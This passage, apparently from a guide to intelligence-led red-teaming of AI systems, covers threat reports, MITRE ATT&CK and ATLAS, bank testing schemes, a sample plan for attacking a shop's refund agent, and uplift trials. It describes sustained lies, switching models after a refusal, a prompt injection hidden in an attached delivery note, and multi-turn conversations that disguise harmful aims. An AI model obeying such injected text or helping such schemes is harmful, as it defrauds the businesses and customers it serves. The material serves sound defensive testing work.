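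Kaspersky, another security company, described an unrelated campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America that started more slowly. The attackers broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they had installed an AI-directed tool, they took control of the network's administrator accounts within three to four days. Criminals as well as spies use AI this way. ReversingLabs recounts Talos's findings on UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking criminal group that uses AI agents for profit against government, media, technology and gaming organisations.

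Government agencies can combine reports from many victims, though their public warnings tend to omit details. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The FBI warned the same month that copies of ARTEX, including a paid edition, were still circulating, although the tool's author had withdrawn it on 8 October. One copy contained a backdoor, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days after the withdrawal, so withdrawing the tool did not keep it from attackers.

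### Forums, markets and incident databases

Researchers can watch attackers on criminal forums before they attack. Cisco Talos, in an account of one investigator who works on such forums, warns against treating attackers as uniformly sophisticated, since some are capable and organised while others are impulsive or know only one trick. Forum users also boast and cheat each other, so an advertisement for an "unstoppable" AI hacking tool is poor evidence that the tool works.

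Prices from completed sales are harder to fake than boasts. Joyce's *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* (2025) reports that the trade in illicit AI tools matured during 2025. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that Google later found underground prices for stolen AI accounts had more than doubled in 2026. The increase suggests that demand has outrun supply, perhaps because more attackers want the best models or because companies close stolen accounts faster, but a planner can't tell which from the price alone. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes attackers using intermediary software and cycling through accounts to get anonymous access to premium models.

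Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect cases largely from news coverage. They help planners find kinds of harm they hadn't thought of, and they can include victims who never called a security firm. But journalists write about what is new or shocking, so the number of entries of each type reflects press attention about as much as crime. A routine scam written with a chatbot probably won't make the news, and a theft that the victim keeps quiet won't appear at all.

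### Changes to the test

Attackers who meet a refusal can go elsewhere, so a red team confined to one model portrays somebody who gives up unusually easily. Suppose an attacker succeeds with a company's model with probability *p*₁ and, after failing there, tries another model and succeeds with probability *p*₂. If the two chances are independent, the overall chance of success is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

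If *p*₁ is 20% and *p*₂ is 50%, both invented figures, the attacker's overall chance is 60%. If better safeguards cut *p*₁ to 5%, a test of the company's model alone would show risk falling by three-quarters, but the attacker's overall chance would fall only to 52.5%.

Safeguards can still help when the alternative model is unreliable. If that model succeeds at a difficult task only 5% of the time, the same improvement cuts the attacker's overall chance of success from 24% to just under 10%. The red team therefore needs to try the task on the models attackers can get, including uncensored ones, and report both figures. The company's developers will want to know how much their model adds, while a bank defending its network cares about the total because it makes no difference to the bank which model the attacker used.

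Account bans also limit attackers less than they appear to. If the provider closes each account after ten tries, someone with 40 stolen or disposable accounts still gets 400 tries. With that many, even a prompt that works one time in a hundred will almost certainly succeed at least once. The test plan should therefore state how many accounts the stand-in attacker may use and what each costs.

Testers may need larger computing budgets than they expect, because a test that stops an agent after a few hundred thousand tokens (short pieces of text) may understate what a real attacker's agent could do. Zorz reports that the planning agents in a single Vapor Panda intrusion went through roughly 1.4 billion tokens of input. At an assumed 30 cents per million tokens, that would cost $420, which is within the $1,000 that RAND allows for an entire amateur operation.

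The easiest change is to include plain lies. Teams that focus on ingenious jailbreaks should first try claiming to own the target and keep up the story for several sessions. As with influence operations, graders then have to judge the work as a whole. The test also needs users who make the same claim truthfully, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everyone. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot", since they have to help people who look for flaws or run red teams for a living.

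The recent campaigns are a reason for red teams to pair a person with an AI agent when they play the attacker. The operator chose the targets and supplied old stolen keys, and the agents did most of the work. A fully automated attacker would lack the keys and the judgement, and a human team without agents would struggle to reach 200 organisations in 11 days.

### The attackers nobody catches

All this evidence is about attackers someone noticed. Suppose 500 unskilled and 100 skilled attackers misuse a service in a year, and the company catches 60% of the unskilled attackers and 5% of the skilled ones.

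| | Real attackers | Share caught | Known cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unskilled | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| Skilled | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Total | 600 | | 305 |
| Skilled share | 16.7% | | 1.6% |

A red team that copied the known cases would make skilled attackers about a tenth as common as they are. Detection distorts the ratio between the two groups by a simple factor. If *d*ₛ is the chance of catching a skilled attacker and *d*ᵤ the chance of catching an unskilled one, then

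known ratio = real ratio × *d*ₛ / *d*ᵤ.

Here the real ratio is 100 to 500, or 1 to 5. Multiplying by 0.05/0.60 gives 1 to 60, which matches the 5 and 300 in the table.

Someone who knew the detection rates could undo the distortion by dividing each count by its rate, which gives 300/0.60 = 500 and 5/0.05 = 100. But the company has to guess the rate for skilled attackers, because it doesn't know how many it missed. If it guesses 10%, it will estimate 50 skilled attackers, and if it guesses 2%, it will estimate 250. Five cases is also few enough for chance to matter. The company could easily have caught three or seven in the same year, and its estimate would then be 60 or 140 even with the right rate. A company can narrow the guess by having skilled testers misuse the service, with permission and without warning the staff who look for abuse, and counting how many get caught, though the result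 holds only for attackers who behave like those testers.

An AI company cannot detect people who run an uncensored model on their own computers, and no statistical adjustment to its records can account for them. Combining sources helps because a security firm may still find a break-in these people commit. OpenAI acknowledges in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that it is only one part of a larger ecosystem.

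Reports can also be out of date by the time they are published. The oldest activity in Anthropic's September 2026 report was about nine months old at publication. The earliest of its 832 banned accounts dated from March 2025, well over a year before most readers saw the analysis. CrowdStrike published within a couple of weeks of Vapor Panda's first use of ARTEX, but a report published that quickly may describe an unfinished investigation. Someone planning a test from early 2026 reports alone would have had no reason to include ARTEX.

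Publishers also have something to gain. On the day that Google released its November tracker, it also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a Google product as the defence against such attacks. Cisco sells security products too. In its September report, Anthropic accuses two Chinese competitors, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. It also chose the report's case studies only from operations that it had disrupted. All of this affects which cases the public hears about, though it doesn't make the findings false. A planner should expect the selection to favour attacks that are new, alarming and already under control.

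### Grading the evidence

NATO forces have long graded intelligence in two parts, rating the source from A to F for reliability and each piece of information from 1 to 6 for credibility. Separate grades make sense because a good source can pass on a bad report. Pentagon weapons testers can start from threat reports that intelligence agencies have already validated, but AI developers mostly have to do the grading themselves.

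The top mark for credibility requires confirmation by an independent source, and independence is easy to misjudge. CyberInsider and ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* both report Google's account of the campaign built in under six hours, but they draw on the same Google research, so a planner who finds both articles still has one source. The use of ARTEX by Chinese-linked groups is better supported, because Microsoft separately reported it for a different group, Storm-0940. YAC News's account of the FBI alert is secondhand, so a planner should get the alert itself before building a test around it.

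A report should state its confidence in each claim separately. Talos does this well. It had medium confidence that the password thief spoke French, based on working notes in that language. For another operator, it considered the evidence that the person spoke Turkish strong but had less confidence that they lived in Türkiye. Attribution will probably get harder, since an AI agent can imitate a known group's habits. That difficulty matters less for most tests than it would to a prosecutor, because the red team needs to know what the attacker wanted and could do, but often doesn't need to know the attacker's nationality.

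A renewal date should depend on how quickly the fact is likely to change. Motives such as greed will keep for a year or more, while tools and prices may go out of date in weeks. In December 2026, a planner might record some of the findings like this:

| Finding | Basis | Confidence | Check again by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some attackers switch models after a refusal | Attackers' own logs, plus separate cases of people using several models | High that it happens, low on how often | June 2027 |
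| State-linked groups use ARTEX | Two security companies, reporting on different groups | High | March 2027 |
| AI helps skilled attackers more than novices | One set of logs of unknown size, partly at odds with an AI company's data | Low | March 2027 |
| Stolen AI accounts cost over twice as much as at the start of 2026 | One company, through the press | Moderate | January 2027 |

Some events should bring a finding's review date forward, such as the release of a much stronger open model or the leak of a new attack tool. If the date passes and nobody has checked the finding, the planner should lower the confidence assigned to it and tell whoever is running a test that relies on it.

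## Turning intelligence into an attack plan

A red team needs an emulation plan to turn graded findings about one attacker into a sequence of test steps with a goal at the end. The findings alone don't establish the order of the steps or when to stop. The planner picks the attacker, collects reports, extracts the attacker's methods and arranges them into a campaign. The planner then decides what the testers may change and records what the plan leaves out. Planners can easily skip these last two tasks because a plan looks finished without them.

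### The ATT&CK catalogue

Security professionals call an attacker's habitual ways of working tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). Planners mostly use ATT&CK as a common language for describing them. ATT&CK is a public catalogue from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. MITRE began building it in 2013 from observations of real intrusions, according to Portland State University's *Adversary Models*.

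The catalogue has three levels. A tactic is the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a network. A technique is a general way of achieving the aim, such as phishing. A procedure is one group's version of the technique, such as sending a fake invoice to everyone in the accounts department. Procedures go out of date fastest, because a group can rewrite its invoice in an afternoon but will still need some way into the network.

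Most of the evidence for MITRE's catalogue comes from published threat intelligence and incident reports, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. MITRE also uses public research on new techniques that closely resemble what attackers already do, because attackers often adopt such techniques quickly. It updates the catalogue twice a year. The current version, released on 13 October 2026, includes attacks on American water utilities, an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and new techniques that involve AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

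An entry in ATT&CK is good evidence that a technique is realistic, but almost no evidence of how common it is. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense collects sightings of techniques from security companies, though it warns that relying on the data those companies supply introduces biases. A planner can reasonably use the sightings to choose between two techniques. Treating them as probabilities would repeat the mistake of copying only the attackers who get caught.

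### From reports on APT29 to test steps

MITRE has published a complete emulation plan for APT29, a hacking group attributed to the Russian government and active since at least 2008. It wrote the original version for its 2019 ATT&CK Evaluations, which test commercial security products against imitations of known attackers.

MITRE's *APT29* describes the group's motives, objectives and usual targets, drawing on 16 public sources and material that outsiders sent in after an open call. The planners used these sources to extract the group's TTPs, matched them to ATT&CK and drew up a typical order of operations.

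The reports described more than one style of attack, so the planners wrote two scenarios, Day 1 and Day 2, that differ in tools and flow. MITRE's *Emulation Plan (ARCHIVED)* bases Day 1 on five malware families that analysts had linked to APT29. Day 1 is therefore a composite operation that the group could plausibly have run, not a re-enactment of a particular break-in.

MITRE's *APT29 Emulation (ARCHIVED)* mentions in its overview of the group a habit of trying to "cast a wide net". In the plan, this habit becomes a broad phishing campaign followed by a quick "smash-and-grab", in which the attackers collect whatever data they can and send it out. In the test, a user first opens a malicious file, and the testers then immediately gather and remove data without pausing to hide. A formal version of the plan lists the intelligence behind each step, so a reviewer who doubts a step can check the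 report it came from. MITRE (2020) allows people to run the plan only with explicit prior permission.

Because Day 1 begins when the user opens the file, it can't show whether an email filter would have stopped the message or whether real employees would have fallen for it. Leaving this out makes sense when testing software that monitors computers for intruders, but a bank using the plan to test its whole organisation would need to add the email stage back.

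Public reports also tend to describe the attackers' software better than their decisions. An investigator can recover a malicious program from a victim's computer, but usually not the conversation in which somebody decided to move to another machine. Planners have to fill such gaps themselves. They should mark each step of the plan as reported, inferred or invented, or readers will assume that every step is equally well supported.

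The planner also has to decide how much freedom the testers get. A good rule is to fix the traits that define the attacker, such as the goal, the budget and the fear of exposure, and to leave the rest open. MITRE Engenuity, a MITRE foundation that ran the Evaluations, carried out the same technique in several ways so that a product couldn't pass by recognising only one version.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Adversary Emulation* offers full plans, which run from first access to the attacker's objective, and much smaller micro plans. An owner who wants to know whether the defenders can stop a particular group needs a full plan, but a micro plan is enough to check whether they notice a particular behaviour.

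A published plan also goes out of date. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* describes MITRE's earlier prototype, for a group called APT3, as a living document that others could update. The owner should check the date of the underlying reports, because a plan downloaded today may show a group as it was six years ago.

### ATLAS and attacks on AI systems

MITRE modelled a second catalogue, ATLAS, on ATT&CK. It covers attacks on AI systems, including poisoning a model's training data, stealing a model and prompt injection. Attacks that use AI to break into an ordinary network fit better in ATT&CK. A red team testing an AI agent with access to company files needs both catalogues, since an attacker might trick the model and then use its access as they would a stolen account's.

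ATLAS is growing quickly. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE had recently worked with Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, on new entries about agents. By November 2025, ATLAS had 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 narrower sub-techniques and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. The training company EC-Council has since counted 170 techniques and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, because techniques and sub-techniques already totaled 140 in November. Cunningham (2026) reports that a project called Secure AI expanded ATLAS further, adding techniques, case studies and ways to respond rapidly to new attacks and emulate them.

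These totals include techniques with both strong and weak evidence behind them. ATT&CK depends mainly on reports of real intrusions, while ATLAS also accepts techniques that have worked only in research. Since ATLAS version 5.0.0, MITRE has given each ATLAS technique a maturity grade. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. The Secure AI project added a filter that lets planners list the techniques at each grade.

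The right grade depends on the purpose of the test. An owner who wants to estimate everyday losses should start with the realized techniques. An owner who wants to bound the worst case should include the demonstrated ones too, because a capable attacker reads the same research. An exploratory test can use techniques of any grade. A low grade is weak evidence that attackers avoid a technique, since victims may not have noticed it or may have kept quiet. The grade also applies to the technique in general, not to its use against a particular kind of product. Criminals may have used prompt injection against an email assistant without trying it on a product like the owner's.

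### Intelligence-led tests in finance

Financial regulators have made this kind of planning routine. The Bank of England and the UK's other financial regulators have run a scheme called CBEST since 2014. The European Central Bank publishes a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which national authorities can adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires important institutions to carry out such tests, under the name threat-led penetration testing.

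The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules under DORA, which follow TIBER-EU closely. Testing is mandatory for systemically important banks, payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and many stock exchanges, clearing houses and large insurers. An authority can excuse an institution whose risk or importance doesn't justify a test. Tests under all three schemes attack the institution's live systems, and almost nobody there knows about them. The Commission wants the tests kept secret because warned defenders would be more alert than usual.

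A specialist threat intelligence provider writes the report that the test depends on. The Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, describes the provider and the testers as independent companies, both hired by the firm under test. The EU rules always require an outside intelligence provider but sometimes allow an institution to use its own testers. One company may supply both teams if it keeps their staff apart.

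The separation is meant to stop the testers from choosing the threat. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) forbids them from unduly influencing the intelligence report before the handover. Otherwise, a team that excels at phishing would have a reason to find that phishing is the main danger, and a team short of time could favour attackers who are easy to imitate.

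In practice the two sides still talk. The Bank of England expects CBEST testers to read early drafts and comment on whether they can carry out the scenarios. This avoids unusable plans, but it also biases the plan towards what the testers know how to do. Somebody should record which scenarios the testers rejected and why. The Bank also requires a "golden thread", meaning that the test plan must show how each step relates to a scenario in the intelligence report and to a system that supports an important service. A reader can then spot a step included only because the testers had a tool for it.

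The schemes divide up the time differently:

| Phase | CBEST | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, including hiring | About 6 weeks | Up to 6 months |
| Threat intelligence | About 10 weeks, including a draft attack plan | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Attack plan | Finished during the testing phase | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Testing | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks |
| Closure | About 4 weeks | Up to 18 weeks, plus the authority's review of the test reports |

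The CBEST phases add up to 34 weeks, or nearly eight months, but the Bank says the average project takes 9 to 12 months. A TIBER-EU test that uses all the time allowed for preparation and closure takes at least 62 weeks. DORA tests have the same 12-week minimum for active testing, and the Commission says gathering intelligence typically takes about four weeks.

Under TIBER-EU, at least 14 weeks pass between the finished intelligence report and the end of testing. That is long by the standards of AI attacks: Vapor Panda's campaign against more than 200 organisations took 11 days. The regulators partly allow for this by keeping the intelligence provider available during the test, so that the testers can ask for new information. An AI developer could separate the same roles on a shorter timetable. One small group could describe the attacker in a week, hand the description to another group that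 builds the attacks, and revise it every month.

### What testers can't do

Real attackers may spend months preparing and don't have to obey the law. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) makes up for this difference with "leg-ups", help that the institution gives the testers when they get stuck, such as a staff account or a description of an internal system. The institution may not simply hand over the target or switch off its defences. Any background information it gives the testers should be something an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and fewer scruples.

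The testers have to log each leg-up, meaning any help they are given during the test. Their final report lists this help, every departure from the plan, and the attack routes that failed as well as those that worked. Without this list, a reader might think the team had broken in unaided when someone had given it initial access.

Attack plans exclude some methods entirely. TIBER-EU contracts prohibit testers from bribing, blackmailing or threatening employees, all of which criminals do. CBEST testers may stop once they could destroy a system, which shows that they could reach it but gives little evidence of how well the firm would recover.

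CBEST also lets a firm fix a serious hole before the test without making the test less realistic. If the intelligence provider finds such a hole while preparing its report, it must tell the firm immediately, and the firm may close it. The testers can then act as though the hole were still open, so they keep the advantage a real attacker would have had. AI testers could do the same with a jailbreak that a developer has just patched, as long as their report makes clear that the patched version no longer allows it.

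The Bank also expects some firms to cheat. Providers must tell the regulator if they suspect that a firm has left weak systems out of the test, warned its security staff or pressed for a flattering report. Firms must likewise report providers who manipulate the process. AI developers who hire their own red teams have the same temptations as these firms.

### What the CBEST tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments. The testers most often portrayed highly capable state attackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. Their most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, an insider, or staff being tricked.

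The weaknesses they exploited were mostly ordinary. Some firms had failed to update their systems or had configured them inconsistently. Employees kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders. Helpdesks made few or no checks on who was calling. Other firms gave accounts more access than they needed, failed to separate important parts of the network, or had alarms too poorly tuned to catch an attack early. The firms' self-assessed scores for threat intelligence work exceeded their targets in all four areas assessed, so knowing a good deal about attackers evidently wasn't enough to fix these basic weaknesses.

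The Bank counted 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. It gave no count of failed attempts, so the figure isn't a success rate and can't show whether firms are improving. The thirteen firms were chosen mainly for their importance, so they can't represent the whole sector. The review is still better than what most AI developers publish, because it pools results across firms and, for the first time in 2025, describes the testers' methods in ATT&CK's terms. Several AI developers could publish a similar joint review without revealing whose product failed which test.

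### Preparing for the last attack

Critics of technique catalogues object that these record past attacks, so defenders who practise against them will become good at stopping last year's attacks while attackers move on to new ones. Managers can also be tempted to treat the catalogue as a checklist and count the techniques covered instead of asking whether the exercise resembles their enemy.

Good evidence supports the complaint about boxes. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues studied products that watch individual computers for signs of attack. Companies use ATT&CK coverage to judge their security, and vendors use it in marketing. The researchers found that many techniques can't be turned into workable detection rules, so full coverage isn't a realistic goal. They also found that two products claiming to cover the same technique don't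 necessarily detect the same real threats.

Suppose, for example, that attackers can carry out a technique in ten ways, and a vendor marks the technique as covered because its product detects two of them. If the test happens to use one of those two, the product scores 100%. Yet it would catch an attacker who picked a way at random only 20% of the time, and it would never catch one who knew which two to avoid.

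If a campaign takes ten steps and the defender has an independent 20% chance of noticing each one, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. So a defence with poor coverage of individual techniques might still catch most careless campaigns, provided somebody acts on the alarm in time. The count of ticked boxes doesn't show either probability.

MITRE's Evaluations avoid part of the problem by running techniques in a realistic order and varying the procedures. But they test how products respond to a particular plan, and after publication a vendor can tune its product to that plan, much as an AI developer can tune a defence to a fixed list of prompts. A good result is evidence of how a product would handle the attacker portrayed. It is weaker evidence of how the product would handle a different attacker, and weaker still of whether a tired analyst would have read the alert.

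The complaint that ATT&CK describes past attacks is weaker, because attackers reuse what works. Vapor Panda's AI agents were new, but they used familiar techniques. ATT&CK's latest version came out four days before the group's campaign began, so it couldn't have included the campaign. A defender who had practised against the techniques already in it would still have been better prepared.

The CBEST results support the same reply less than they seem to. Old weaknesses still let testers into major financial firms, but intelligence providers had written the scenarios largely from past attacks, and the testers found the weaknesses that such attacks exploit. A test built that way could hardly have shown that a new kind of attack mattered more.

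The European Central Bank tells testers to combine the techniques of several relevant attackers instead of copying an old scenario, and to find another way when they meet an obstacle. One of the three or more scenarios may be a "scenario-X", based on methods that experts expect but nobody has yet seen. The limit of one seems about right for a bank, whose likely attackers have long records. An AI developer has a shorter record to work from, so it might reasonably base half its scenarios on methods that only researchers have shown to work.

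How misleading past attacks are also depends on what the plan copies from them. The objection applies fully to a test that relies on exact strings and file names. But a plan can be faithful to the evidence without replaying old attacks if it fixes the attacker's goal, budget and risk tolerance and leaves the wording of each attack to the testers.

### A plan for testing a shop's AI agent

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that answers customers, reads the files they attach, looks up orders and issues refunds. The shop wants to know whether the two refund scammers described earlier could make a living by scamming the agent. The red team works on a copy of the shop, with invented customers and play money.

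| Part of the plan | What it contains | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Two people with ordinary programming skills, $500 a month and free evenings, who don't mind losing accounts | Assumed, to be checked against the shop's fraud records |
| Goal | Refunds averaging $200 for goods that they keep | Assumed from their motive |
| Entry point | The customer chat, through newly opened accounts | Open to anybody |
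| Step 1 | Read the refund policy and place some small orders | Inferred |
| Step 2 | Claim that a parcel never arrived, and stick to the story if the agent objects | Attackers' logs show that plain lies often work on AI models |
| Step 3 | After a refusal, return with a new account and a reworded claim | Inferred from their willingness to lose accounts |
| Step 4 | Attach a delivery note with a line telling the agent to record the goods as returned | A known technique, but a guess for this type of attacker |
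| Step 5 | Repeat whatever worked until the shop notices | Inferred from their motive |
| Stopping rule | End the run after ten refunds, after a week without one, or when the week's money is gone | Assumed from their budget and patience |

The testers may change the wording, the order of steps 2 to 4, and the sums they claim. They aren't allowed to rent a computing cluster to search for better attacks, because the fraudsters couldn't afford one. If the agent reaches a real customer's data or a real payment system, the team stops immediately, even if the fraudsters would have continued.

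The shop should also send in honest customers whose parcels really did go missing, to check that the agent doesn't simply refuse everybody.

The plan leaves out stolen accounts, help from a warehouse worker, and phone calls to the shop's staff. The calls are the most serious omission, since a fraudster who fails in the chat might well call instead. The result will therefore apply only to the chat, and this limit should appear next to it in the report.

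At $1 an attempt, $500 a month pays for about 115 attempts a week. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, which is the fraudsters' break-even rate, the chance of a whole week without a success is 0.995¹¹⁵, or about 56%. Under the stopping rule, a real pair would therefore often give up on a scam that was just about worth their time, and a red team that copied them only once would often report that the agent was safe.

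The shop can learn more without making its testers more patient than real fraudsters by repeating the week with different testers, who won't all tell the same story. If the attempts are independent and succeed at the break-even rate, testers would fail in all of four such weeks only about 10% of the time.

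## Choosing and equipping the people and tools that play the attacker

The shop still needs somebody to play the two scammers. It could pay strangers on a crowd-work site, ask its own engineers, offer a bounty, run a list of old attacks or have an AI model attack the chat. The same plan would probably produce a different success rate with each option, because the stand-ins differ in skill, access and reasons for working.

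A weak or impatient stand-in misses attacks that real attackers would find, so the system looks safer than it is. A stand-in with too much access or help succeeds where real attackers would fail, so the system looks weaker than it is. Most common stand-ins can err in both directions:

| Stand-in | Closest real attacker | Why the system may look too safe | Why it may look too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
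| Crowd workers | Casual or curious misusers | They have little skill, time or reason to persist | They may report shocking answers that no attacker could use |
| In-house staff | Insiders, or outsiders who have studied the product for months | They share the designers' assumptions | They know things that most attackers don't |
| Subject experts | Trained professionals with bad intentions | They may know little about getting round safeguards | They ask better questions than a novice and notice wrong answers |
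| Bounty hunters | Capable freelance criminals | They skip slow work and attacks that someone has already reported | They report brief oddities as well as usable attacks |
| Fixed prompt sets | People who paste in known jailbreaks | The prompts never change in response to the defence | Some requests wouldn't help an attacker |
| Optimisation methods that need the model's internals | Attackers with a model they can download | They ignore plain lies and the software around the model | They use access that customers of a hosted model lack |
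| AI models as attackers | Well-funded or highly automated groups | They may miss new kinds of attack | They make many tries, sometimes with feedback that real attackers don't get |

Developers often use several stand-ins to cover one another's gaps. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model anyone can download, lists a public bounty, an outside cyber evaluation, external red-teaming, and the company's own human and automated red-teaming. Such a mix covers more kinds of attacker, but the developer should report each result separately, because a pooled rate would mostly reflect whichever stand-in made the most attempts, usually the automated one.

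### Crowd workers, staff and subject experts

Crowd workers are cheap and numerous, but most know little about the subject. They are reasonable stand-ins for people who try something forbidden out of curiosity or spite, but poor ones for anyone with a plan. Open competitions attract more skilled attackers, though their ability varies. Nasr and colleagues warn that the vast majority of entries may come from beginners or from people who submit repeatedly, so judging a defence by the average contestant can make it look stronger than it is. A system owner worried about the worst case should look at the results of the best few contestants instead.

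In-house testers know the product and can often read its documentation and logs, which gives them a head start on most outsiders. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 15 red teamers, found that the same people often attacked a system and recommended the fixes. This is efficient, but it gives testers a reason not to look too hard for flaws that would be awkward to deal with. Few of the interviewees used research on real users to decide which harms to test. One company partly made up for this by having experienced customers act as attackers alongside its professional testers. The shop could do the same with customers who often ask for refunds, since they may know which stories get a refund from the agent.

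Subject experts are most useful for judging whether an answer would work. They can ask precise questions and notice a wrong step, so they represent a trained professional well but are a poor stand-in for a beginner, who may not know what to ask and may follow bad advice for a month. Experts may also not know how to get past a refusal, so it makes sense to pair them with somebody who does.

### Well-meaning novices in place of malicious ones

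AI developers particularly want to know how much a model would help a beginner do serious harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines this "uplift" as the advantage a determined user gains from the model over existing documents, search engines and software. Researchers can measure it by comparing novices given AI with novices given only the internet. The participants are well-meaning volunteers, so how well the result applies to real attackers depends partly on how closely the volunteers resemble them.

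Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

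The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. It therefore seems likely that these models helped these people modestly, and unlikely that they produced a fourfold improvement.

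However, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large improvement on different tasks. It gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that included such experts. Both studies used novices and models from around mid-2025, but only Hong and colleagues asked the novices to keep cells alive and handle samples. Both groups in that laboratory study named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A stand-in has to attempt the step where a real attacker would get stuck, and for a beginner in biology that step may be hands-on laboratory work.

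Several conditions in the laboratory trial probably made novices look less dangerous than they could be. They had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours), and they weren't allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help. A patient attacker could study every night for a year. Other conditions had the opposite effect. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, nobody had to work in secret, and the AI models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

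Randomisation makes the two groups comparable with each other, but both still differ from real attackers in these ways. For example, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it couldn't measure any help that AI gives with those tasks.

Motivation is harder to imitate. Zhang and colleagues paid most of their written-task participants by the hour, with no reward for performance. The researchers considered this a protection against cheating, but it also gave participants little reason to push the models hard. The models alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so some participants would have done better to copy the model's answer. Hong and colleagues offered a bonus for completing the study, but 40% of the AI group still never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. A determined attacker might learn to use the tools better, or might use them just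 as poorly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that findings from benign tasks don't readily carry over to malicious ones.

Trials like these are too slow to run before every release. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, published the reflections of someone who helped run the laboratory trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. The post suggests holding trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that companies run on each model. That seems the best use for trials, especially as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, lists earlier laboratory trials with only eight and ten participants. The METR post also notes that the trial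 covered only one kind of threat. A trial of expert teams would be harder to arrange, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

### Fixed prompt sets and the Scale AI test

A fixed prompt set costs little to run and gives every model the same questions, so it is useful for comparing models. Microsoft's red team considers running one a different activity from red-teaming. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks measure known harms, while a red team can explore harms nobody has defined yet.

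An owner who tests a model only against old attacks can underestimate what a strong attacker could do, as OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) reran human-written prompt injections from a 2025 competition, and the model resisted them all after one grading mistake was corrected. They also tried strong attacks and unfamiliar scenarios held back from the model's training. Many of these attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's AI attacker. The model's resistance in these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of the shortfall may be grading noise, and the researchers chose many of the attacks for their strength, so these figures don't estimate everyday risk.

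*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a large test that Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, published in November 2026. People wrote 1,849 single-message prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Scale sent the prompts to six models in September, and an AI judge counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

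A difference that large probably reflects a real difference in how the models respond to a single harmful request. It is weaker evidence of how they respond to an attacker who keeps trying. A success rate below 1% still allows up to 18 of the 1,849 prompts to succeed, and an attacker may need only one. An attacker who is refused can also split the job up, as those in Talos's logs did. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) notes that most research on red-teaming language models still relies on simplified single-message prompts. A researcher interviewed for it gave the example of a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb when asked directly, but gives detailed instructions after a longer conversation that hides the purpose.

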